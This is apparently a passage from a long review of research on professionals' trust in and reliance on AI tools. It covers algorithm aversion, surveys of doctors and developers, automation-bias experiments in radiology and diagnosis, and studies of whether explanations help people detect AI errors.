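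The model was more accurate in every experiment. People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90 to 97 per cent larger when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen both the model and a person make forecasts, although 83 per cent of them had seen the model do better.

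Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing their own larger errors did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves. Confidence did not fully explain their choices, since most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster bet on the human.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when told it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. The average weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards a suggestion, was 0.30 among those told the advice came from other people and 0.45 among those told it came from an algorithm. In another experiment, 88 per cent of participants chose to base their pay on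 an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, and 66 per cent chose the algorithm's estimate over their own.

Logg and colleagues point out that the two sets of results are compatible. Their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the earlier experiments, people who had not seen the model perform also preferred it or were indifferent. The results suggest that people start out willing to use an algorithm and give up on it after they see it err.

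Surveys show professionals' use of AI rising. If professionals behaved like Dietvorst's participants, it would fall as they gained experience of AI's errors. One likely reason for the difference is that the participants had to accept all of the model's predictions or none, whereas a professional can accept an AI tool's draft and rewrite a paragraph. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

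Logg and colleagues also compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 online workers. Both groups guessed the weight in the photograph and forecast three events, such as whether Britain would formally start to leave the European Union by a certain date. The online workers relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from people, while the professionals relied little on either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online workers', though this result rests on only three events. The professionals' behaviour looks more like confidence in their own judgement than distrust of machines, similar to that of the plant operators who worked by hand when they were sure of their own skill.

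### Auditors who discount their firm's AI

In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effect in auditors. An earlier draft, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment with 170 audit seniors, who rank below an audit manager. Their client was a bank that had to estimate how much it would lose on its loans. Evidence from the auditors' firm indicated that the bank's estimate was too low, which would make its profits look too high. The researchers told some auditors that this evidence came from the firm's human specialists and others that it came from the firm's AI system, and described the accuracy and reliability of both sources in identical words.

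When the bank had produced its estimate by a structured process, using detailed market data, auditors proposed smaller corrections if the contradictory evidence came from AI. They did not discount the AI's evidence when the bank had relied on the judgement of its loan officers and credit analysts. So auditors were warier of AI only when the client's case looked strong, but this could still let a biased estimate through.

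The auditors had not chosen the AI system their firm adopted. A manager who counted how many of them opened its reports would have concluded that adoption was complete. Trust may therefore matter after a purchase even if it did not affect the decision to buy. A firm can also influence its staff's trust. Gies College of Business (2025) describes a later study by Commerford and Ulla in which reliance depended on how a firm described its AI's ability to adapt.

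### What doctors use and what they ask for

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 US doctors. Of those who answered the question, 72 per cent said they used AI for at least one task in their practice, compared with 48 per cent in 2024 and 38 per cent in 2023, although the association changed the list of tasks between surveys. Its headline figure of 81 per cent for 2026 also includes doctors who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered.

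| Task | Doctors using AI for it, 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Documenting visits, charts or billing codes | 21% | 28% |
| Summarising patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Drafting replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

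About three-quarters of doctors said AI gave them an advantage in caring for patients, but 40 per cent were as concerned as they were excited about it. Patient privacy was the only area where more of them expected AI to do harm than good. Seventy per cent had serious concerns about students and trainees losing skills, compared with 28 per cent about losing their own.

The American Medical Association also asked doctors what would help them adopt AI tools. 88 per cent rated it important that a trusted organisation validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time, and 86 per cent wanted assurances about data privacy. Only 48 per cent rated recommendations from leaders in their practice or specialty as important, and 44 per cent said the same of whether other doctors they knew used the tool. Doctors ranked clear rules on liability first among regulatory measures that would increase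 their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it.

Doctors sometimes adopt AI tools before such conditions are met. OpenEvidence is a free, advertising-funded chatbot that answers medical questions with citations. According to an NBC report summarised in Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*, about 65 per cent of US doctors used it in April 2026, across almost 27 million clinical encounters. NBC also reported concern about a lack of rigorous studies of the chatbot's effect on patients.

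The 65 per cent figure comes from the company and is hard to reconcile with the association's survey. Only 39 per cent of doctors in that survey used AI to summarise research and standards of care, the task closest to what OpenEvidence does. Use may have grown between the survey in January and the company's count in April. The company may also count doctors who opened the chatbot once, whereas the association asked about tools that doctors had incorporated into their practice. Neither figure measures how accurate OpenEvidence is.

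A smaller survey suggests that people who use AI may trust it less than people who don't. epocrates' *Survey* (2026) covered 519 clinicians, about seven in ten of whom used AI at work. Lack of trust was a problem for 82 per cent of all respondents and for 89 per cent of users, which implies roughly 66 per cent of non-users. The simplest version of the theory that trust drives adoption predicts the reverse. However, epocrates sells a medical reference app and has a commercial interest in the subject, and "lack of trust" could include patients' distrust as well as the clinician's own. Users may also complain more because they have seen more errors.

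### Lawyers, programmers and scientists

Use in law has grown from a lower base. Surveys cited by Williams found that 14 per cent of legal professionals used generative AI, rising to 26 per cent in 2025. A later survey found that about 40 per cent of organisations used it in 2026, which doesn't mean that 40 per cent of lawyers did. In a 2026 survey of in-house legal leaders, the main obstacle for those who had not adopted AI was uncertainty about which tools were useful for legal work. This fits Davis's theory better than one based on trust.

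The website Stack Overflow has surveyed software developers about AI since 2023. Respondents choose to take part, so they may not represent all developers, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 62 per cent in 2024 and 79 per cent in 2025. But the share who trusted the accuracy of AI output fell from 43 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*.

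In the latest survey, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48.0 per cent of the 14,304 people who answered trusted AI output when they could easily verify it. Another 16.3 per cent trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions, and the same share trusted it only for low-risk tasks. Just 6.6 per cent trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions, while 12.3 per cent did not trust it for most work. Yet 83 per cent of respondents used at least one AI tool, according to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026).

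Stack Overflow says trust in AI rose from 31 to 87 per cent in a year. The 87 per cent combines the first four answers, so it includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks. The 2025 survey asked about trust in the accuracy of AI output, so the two figures don't measure the same thing, and trust may have risen much less.

Anthropic found a similar mixture in interviews with 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists. Its own model, Claude, conducted the interviews, and Anthropic published the findings in December 2025. Concerns about trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI in 79 per cent of the scientists' interviews, but 91 per cent of the scientists wanted more help from AI in their research. They mostly used it for tasks such as reviewing literature, writing and coding, and seldom for generating hypotheses.

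### Why people use tools they don't trust

An unreliable tool can be worth using if its output is quick to check. Suppose a programmer needs code that would take her 30 minutes to write. She asks an AI tool for it, spends 5 minutes testing the result, and writes the code herself if it fails. Even if the tool succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, she spends an average of 5 + 0.6 × 30 = 23 minutes, which saves her 7 minutes.

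More generally, let *c* be the time it takes to check the output, *w* the time it takes to do the work by hand and *p* the tool's success rate. Ignoring the time spent on the request, the tool saves time when:

*c* + (1 − *p*)*w* < *w*, or *p* > *c*/*w*

The tool has to succeed more than 17 per cent of the time if checking takes 5 minutes, and more than 83 per cent if it takes 25. This assumes that checking catches every error. When it doesn't, the user also has to consider the harm a missed error could do, and needs more confidence in the tool before using it.

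This fits how programmers use AI. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 per cent used AI to generate code in areas they knew well, but only 20 per cent used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. A programmer can test familiar code before anyone depends on it, but a mistake in a live system may reach customers immediately.

Low stakes and easy checking explain less about doctors' use of AI. Their fastest-growing use is summarising research, where a mistake could affect treatment, and epocrates notes that a summary of a wide body of evidence is much harder to verify than an answer about one guideline. Time pressure is a likely reason doctors use these summaries anyway. A doctor with another patient waiting may not have time to search the literature properly, so her alternative to the AI summary is often her own memory, and she might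 reasonably prefer the summary even if she only half trusts it.

Colleagues' habits may matter more than doctors say. Fewer than half of them rated other doctors' use of a tool as important, but people are poor judges of what influences them. In a 2008 study of home energy use by Nolan and colleagues, Californians rated their neighbours' behaviour as the least important reason for saving energy, although it predicted their own behaviour better than the other reasons did. Nobody has shown that doctors make the same mistake about AI. Colleagues can also discourage people from using AI or lead them to hide it. In Anthropic's interviews, 69 per cent of the professionals mentioned a social stigma around using AI at work.

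### When the employer chooses

A doctor can use OpenEvidence on her phone without asking anyone, but her hospital decides which software reads its X-rays. The people who buy that software compare prices, security and contract terms, and most of them are not radiologists. Their trust in the vendor may decide the purchase, while the radiologists' trust affects how they use the output. Similarly, in some of the criminal courts described earlier, many judges ignored the risk scores available to them.

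Adoption can also be almost automatic. Williams notes that publishers have built generative AI into the research platforms lawyers already use daily, so a lawyer may start using it because a summary appears above her search results. Her firm may not have made a deliberate decision either, since nearly half of law firm respondents in one survey he cites had no AI policy and most had received no training in generative AI.

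An employer's approval may partly replace the professional's own assessment of a tool. In the American Medical Association's survey, 71 per cent of doctors were concerned about patient privacy when they used AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42 per cent for tools their institution provided. But 55 per cent wanted their employer to consult them about adopting AI, and another 30 per cent wanted responsibility for it.

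UTAUT accounts for these patterns better than the alternatives. Usefulness explains why doctors adopt tools that save them time, as the original model would predict, and facilitating conditions explain why use spreads when a tool is free or already on the screen. General trust predicts use poorly, since developers' use rose in a year when their trust fell. Trust seems to matter more in deciding which tasks people give to a tool they already use, especially when errors are harmful and hard to catch.

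That judgement rests on surveys that did not record how people used each tool, so trust could have effects that the surveys missed. A hospital could test the judgement by giving half its departments, chosen at random, a detailed record of an AI tool's errors and then logging how staff in all departments used the tool for each task. If the record changed how often doctors used the tool for diagnosis but not for drafting letters, that would support the idea that trust matters most where the tool's output is hard to check.

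## Whether professionals can tell when the AI is wrong

The arguments for predictable AI tools and for checking their output both assume that expertise lets people catch errors. A programmer gains little from testing AI-written code if she can't recognise a bad result. A radiologist who knows that her software is weak on bedside films must still read those films correctly while looking at its suggestion. A lawyer who looks up every citation must notice when a real case doesn't support her argument. Researchers have tested this assumption, mostly in medicine, by deliberately giving professionals wrong advice.

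### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category and a heat map they could switch off. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

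Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got only 45.5 per cent of the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. That figure is a rough estimate because there were only five radiologists in this group. They had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher.

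Because the figures don't compare reading with and without AI, the gap between the columns combines the help radiologists got from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Someone who copied every suggestion in the last 40 cases without looking at the images would have scored 70 per cent. The very experienced radiologists did about as well, averaging about 71 per cent, while the inexperienced averaged about 62 per cent.

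Experts did better in a smaller experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. In some cases, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these cases unremarkable without the AI's marks and only 23 per cent with them. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60 to 47 per cent, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63 per cent. With 30 readings per group in each condition, the study is too small to show that experts are immune to false alarms, but it suggests that the effect of experience depends on the task.

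Professionals may find it harder to notice what a tool has missed. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. Radiologists would not catch these errors by inspecting the AI's marks, because the missed cancers are unmarked.

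People may follow bad advice from colleagues as readily as bad advice from AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. If so, teaching professionals about the particular weaknesses of AI may not be enough to protect them from bad advice.

### Doctors trained to question AI

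*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, and for each one they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), conventional sources or both.

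Half the doctors received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, which contained no errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three doctors who didn't know which group a participant belonged to then scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
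|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The advice was optional, but about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The effect on the altered cases was probably larger than the difference between the groups' averages, because half the cases in the second group had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the adjusted difference on the three altered cases was about 28 points.

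Because the researchers assigned doctors to the groups at random, the planted errors are the likely cause of the lower scores. But the trial had no group that worked without AI. Doctors who spotted a planted error and ignored it still lacked the correct advice the other group received, so misplaced trust may not explain the whole difference. Sánchez also points out that every participant had taken the course. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the harm, but it did not test whether untrained doctors would have done worse. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way of prompting doctors to be more careful.

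### Professionals who reject good advice

A doctor who ignored the AI would avoid every planted error but would also lose its correct advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15 years' experience, who classified images of skin lesions with AI support. The support raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point.

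When dermatologists were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in 10.0 per cent of cases (139 of 1,384). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 85.6 per cent (487 of 569). They mostly kept their answers whether the AI was right or wrong, so the second figure does not show that they were good at spotting its errors. They gained 139 correct answers by switching and lost 82, a net gain of 57. Accepting the AI's answer in all of these cases would have gained them 1,384 and lost them 569, a net gain of 815.

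More experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI, which would protect them from wrong advice even if they were no better at recognising it.

Doctors may also fail to benefit from language models that outperform them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 for complex cases. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers suggested that doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or written poor prompts, but did not test either explanation.

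The wider medical literature reports both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Most found that people did better with AI on the outcomes measured. Ten of the 57 studies that measured trust reported problems with it, such as doctors accepting incorrect recommendations or dismissing alerts. In some, trust collapsed after users saw an error, even though the system was performing as well as they should have expected.

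The review can't show how often stated trust differs from actual reliance. Of those 57 studies, 41 used questionnaires or similar self-reports, 17 observed behaviour, and only six compared trust or reliance with a standard of correctness. These numbers overlap because a study may use more than one method.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine doctors each judged 21 AI recommendations about fictional patients. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, rated their trust in it from 1 to 7, and then learned whether it was correct.

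Participants accepted 50 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 83.5 per cent of the correct ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. They also rated their trust about 0.8 points lower for wrong advice, before they knew it was wrong. Many people apparently had some doubts about a recommendation but accepted it anyway, although the averages don't show whether the same person both doubted and accepted it.

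Seeing errors did not always make participants lose trust in the AI. The first four recommendations were correct and the next two were wrong. After that, the order of correct and wrong recommendations differed between two sets of cases, and trust declined over the rest of one set but not the other. On the 17th case, when both groups again received correct advice, 53 of the 68 participants accepted it.

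The results have several limitations. An online survey company recruited the participants, and nobody verified their qualifications. Most were nurses, and the researchers did not intend to test their ability to diagnose independently. One group had only 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted its 50 missing answers as rejections. Excluding these, participants rejected 13 per cent of correct advice and accepted 52 per cent of wrong advice. Participants did not record their own answers before seeing the AI's advice, so the AI may not have caused all of their mistakes.

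### Why language models are hard to predict

Professionals could make up for some of this if they knew in advance which tasks a tool does badly. People learn this more easily when the tool's errors follow a simple pattern, but a language model's errors rarely do.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked online respondents, not professionals, to estimate how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. Respondents then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The dataset contains 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, respondents did not revise their estimate. They tended to revise it when the questions seemed related, and more often after a wrong answer than a right one.

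Inferring that someone who solves hard problems can also solve easier ones is sensible with people, but it can mislead users about language models. A colleague who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do school arithmetic. One language model in the study calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed a basic arithmetic question. It also kept track of football players as they swapped positions, but failed a problem with nearly the same wording.

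A more capable model can lead to worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that are perfect at arithmetic. Model A can do nothing else, while Model B can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Someone who tries Model A learns to use it only for arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. Someone who sees Model B solve a multivariable problem may give it all three types of problem. If she gives it equal numbers of each, a third of its answers will be wrong.

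How much this matters depends on the cost of a mistake. Let *b* be the user's belief that the model will answer correctly, and let *α* be the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. She should use the model when:

*b* ≥ *α*/(1 + *α*)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a professional needs to be at least 50 per cent confident that the AI is right before relying on it. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm, she needs to be 99 per cent confident. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' performance, with 1 as a perfect score. At the 50 per cent threshold, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. At 99 per cent it had the worst, 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392. People's expectations were a poorer guide to GPT-4 when mistakes did more harm, because people were too confident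 that it would correctly answer some questions it got wrong.

The differences at the higher threshold are small, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate people's beliefs about most questions. The language models are also old, but newer ones still fail in surprising places. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants.

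The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. Some decline is inevitable, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get four independent questions all right only about 89 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The scores are therefore a poor guide to error rates in legal or medical work.

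A professional can conclude too much from one success with an AI model. Suppose a lawyer gives a model a lease and finds its summary accurate. If a trainee had written the summary, she could reasonably expect him to summarize a similar lease accurately. With the model, she would do better to try several similar leases, and to run each more than once, before deciding how closely to check the next summary.

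### When errors are rare

Wrong advice was far more common in these experiments than in most professional work. Dratsch and colleagues made 30 per cent of the last 40 suggestions wrong, and Choudhury and colleagues made 52 per cent wrong. Researchers use high error rates because, with one error in a thousand cases, they would need a huge number of cases to see how people respond to errors.

An experiment overstates the total harm if its AI is wrong more often than the AI used in practice. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists rated 54.5 per cent of mammograms incorrectly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. At that rate, 300 wrong suggestions per 1,000 mammograms would lead to about 164 incorrect ratings. If only 20 suggestions per 1,000 were wrong, they would lead to at most 20 incorrect ratings, even if the radiologists missed every error.

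But professionals may be more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. Plant operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, and a radiologist who has seen 500 correct suggestions has better grounds for trust than one who has seen ten. Dratsch told RSNA that automation bias may become a concern in mammography screening because the work is repetitive and highly standardised. However, a radiologist may take more care with a real patient than with a test image. None of these experiments varied the error rate to find out which effect is stronger.

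Rare errors also make scepticism more costly. Suppose professionals accept half of wrong recommendations and reject 16.5 per cent of correct ones, as in the study by Choudhury and colleagues, and that each rejection of correct advice leads to a mistake. For 1,000 recommendations, the results would be:

| | 500 are wrong | 50 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 250 | 25 |
| Correct advice rejected | 82 | 157 |
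| Total mistakes | 332 | 182 |
| Mistakes if they accept everything | 500 | 50 |

The same judgement prevents 168 mistakes with the unreliable tool but adds 132 with the reliable one. Real professionals would probably reject less advice from a better tool, and they can investigate a doubtful recommendation instead of rejecting it outright. Still, as a tool improves, a professional needs stronger evidence before she overrules it.

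Results from practice are more encouraging than the experiments with planted errors. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women that compared AI-supported reading with the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI. Even if the AI's errors often led radiologists to miss cancers, its benefits outweighed that harm. The trial does not show how often radiologists noticed the errors, and its results apply to one AI system in one country's screening programme.

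Professionals may also become less able to notice errors as they get used to AI. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of procedures in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The researchers only compared the two periods, so changes in the mix of patients or the time of year could explain the decline. If the decline reflects lost skill, these doctors would have become worse at finding growths that the software misses.

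Some AI failures are nearly impossible to see from individual cases, however skilled the professional. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warned staff about patients at risk of sepsis, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor could notice that many alerts were false, but had no alert to question for most patients with sepsis. Counting the missed cases required comparing the model's output with what happened to thousands of patients.

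## Whether explanations improve reliance or only increase it

Supporters of interpretability expect professionals to catch more of an AI tool's errors if they can see the tool's reasons. Many experiments have tested this, but the results depend on what the researchers measured. Some asked people how much they trusted a tool, others counted correct decisions, and fewer compared how often people accepted right advice with how often they accepted wrong advice. Only that comparison shows whether an explanation helped people tell right advice from wrong or, like the radiologist's more persuasive display described earlier, led them to accept more of both.

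### Two meta-analyses

Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies of explainability and trust, most of which measured trust with questionnaires. The average correlation was 0.196, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. This is weak on the scale used in their article, where weak means between 0.1 and 0.3, although they call it moderate in the abstract. At that level, explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Results differed widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any one tool.

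People may care more about who made a tool than about how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a Vienna project in which residents helped design a platform that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculations did little to change residents' trust, which came largely from believing that researchers, not a for-profit company, had built the tool.

Haag analysed accuracy instead, using 33 experiments from 27 articles. The experiments compared people working without AI, people given only AI advice, and people given both advice and an explanation. Haag expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary.

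| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

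Most of the benefit came from the advice, and explanations added little. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, for example, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 standard deviations is about one percentage point, and 0.52 is about six.

Even the small benefit of explanations may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking for problems such as unclear random assignment, participants removed after the experiment began and selective reporting. The four studies at high risk reported the largest gains. Without them, the data are compatible with no effect.

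The kind of explanation made no clear difference either. The effect was 0.11 for explanations that pointed to influential features, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Differences this small could easily arise by chance. Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than the kind of explanation.

Haag's analysis covers only accuracy, so it can't show whether people became better at telling right advice from wrong. We have to look at individual experiments for that.

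### Clinicians and chest X-rays

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked online participants to judge whether reviews were positive or negative and to answer law school admission test questions, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Their final answers were no more accurate with explanations than with only the AI's answer and confidence level.

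Later experiments found similar problems among professionals. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 US hospital clinicians, including doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, examined their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0 per cent.

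The clinicians then saw predictions from AI models, some reasonably accurate and others deliberately biased. One biased model diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for a biased model could highlight parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis.

| Change in accuracy from 73.0% | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +2.9 points | −11.3 points |
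| Prediction with heat map | +4.4 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they used the biased models. Showing them heat maps recovered about 2.3 of those points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may not have helped at all. If clinicians had used the maps to catch the biased models, their accuracy should have returned to about 73 per cent.

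*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared two kinds of explanation in a study of 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, who read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some explanations marked the relevant area of the X-ray, while others showed similar images from past cases. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8 per cent of the time with marked areas and 85.3 per cent with similar images. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent. Marked areas therefore helped physicians more than similar images did when the advice was correct, but not when it was wrong. Physicians also spent less time considering the advice when they saw marked areas, which suggests that the marks made the advice easier to accept without making it easier to check.

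There is less evidence from other professions. The experiment by Commerford and colleagues, for example, found that auditors discounted evidence because it came from their firm's AI, but it did not test whether an explanation would have changed their minds.

### More acceptance, little more discernment

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows in detail how explanations change people's decisions, although its 240 participants were ordinary car buyers. They judged from photographs and specifications whether the price of each used car was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave its own verdict, and some participants also saw a short explanation of it. The researchers chose cars so that the AI was right on exactly three-quarters of them.

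| | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% | +4.7 points |
| Accepted wrong advice | 60.0% | 62.3% | +2.3 points |
| Gap between the two | 9.9 points | 12.3 points | +2.4 points |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | +3 points |

The increase in accepting correct advice was statistically reliable, but the changes in accepting wrong advice and in the gap were not. Participants would have done better still by accepting every verdict, since the AI was right 75 per cent of the time. They overrode it in 30.5 per cent of cases, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

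The experiment also tested another form of transparency, in which some participants saw separate AI verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, as well as the overall verdict. When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent, but raised acceptance of wrong advice more, from 62.5 to 75.0 per cent. Participants apparently took agreement as confirmation, although all the verdicts came from the same model and the AI was no more accurate on those cars. When the separate verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

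Across all the cars, this display raised acceptance of correct advice by 4.9 points and of wrong advice by 6.1 points. If people responded the same way to a weaker AI, the display would make them less accurate whenever the AI was right on fewer than about 55 per cent of cars. A diagnostic tool could similarly mislead a doctor by reporting that a scan and blood tests both support its diagnosis, if one model interpreted both.

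### Trust and responsibility

Explanations might lead people to accept wrong advice because they make a tool seem competent. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, examined this with 200 online participants who judged whether cars were worth more than $15,000. About half saw which features had influenced the AI's answer. The researchers altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and participants never learned whether their own answers were correct. Over 12 cars, participants gave up an average of one correct answer for a wrong one and corrected 0.6 wrong answers.

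Participants also rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the result. Those who found it more transparent tended to see it as more competent and more responsible for the result, and people who held either belief more strongly tended to switch to wrong answers more often. But among people with similar beliefs about competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent switched to wrong answers less often. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people scrutinise advice but also encourages them to defer to it, and that deference had the larger effect.

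The idea that people hand over responsibility matters for professionals, who remain answerable even if they feel less responsible. But the experiment is weak evidence that explanations caused the harm. Explanations made the AI seem only slightly more transparent, by an estimated 0.19 standard deviations, and perceived transparency had an overall effect of 0.17 on wrong switches. Multiplying the two gives an effect of about 0.03. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and making wrong switches was 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Participants also gave their ratings after finishing the task, so their decisions may have shaped their beliefs.

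In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found no reliable effect of explanations on over-reliance. They asked about 300 online participants to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict whether students would graduate or drop out. Participants saw an AI's predictions, which were wrong for four of the 15 students. For some participants, the AI explained each prediction by highlighting the three facts that best fitted it. Participants' stated trust correlated only weakly (0.25) with how often they agreed with the AI.

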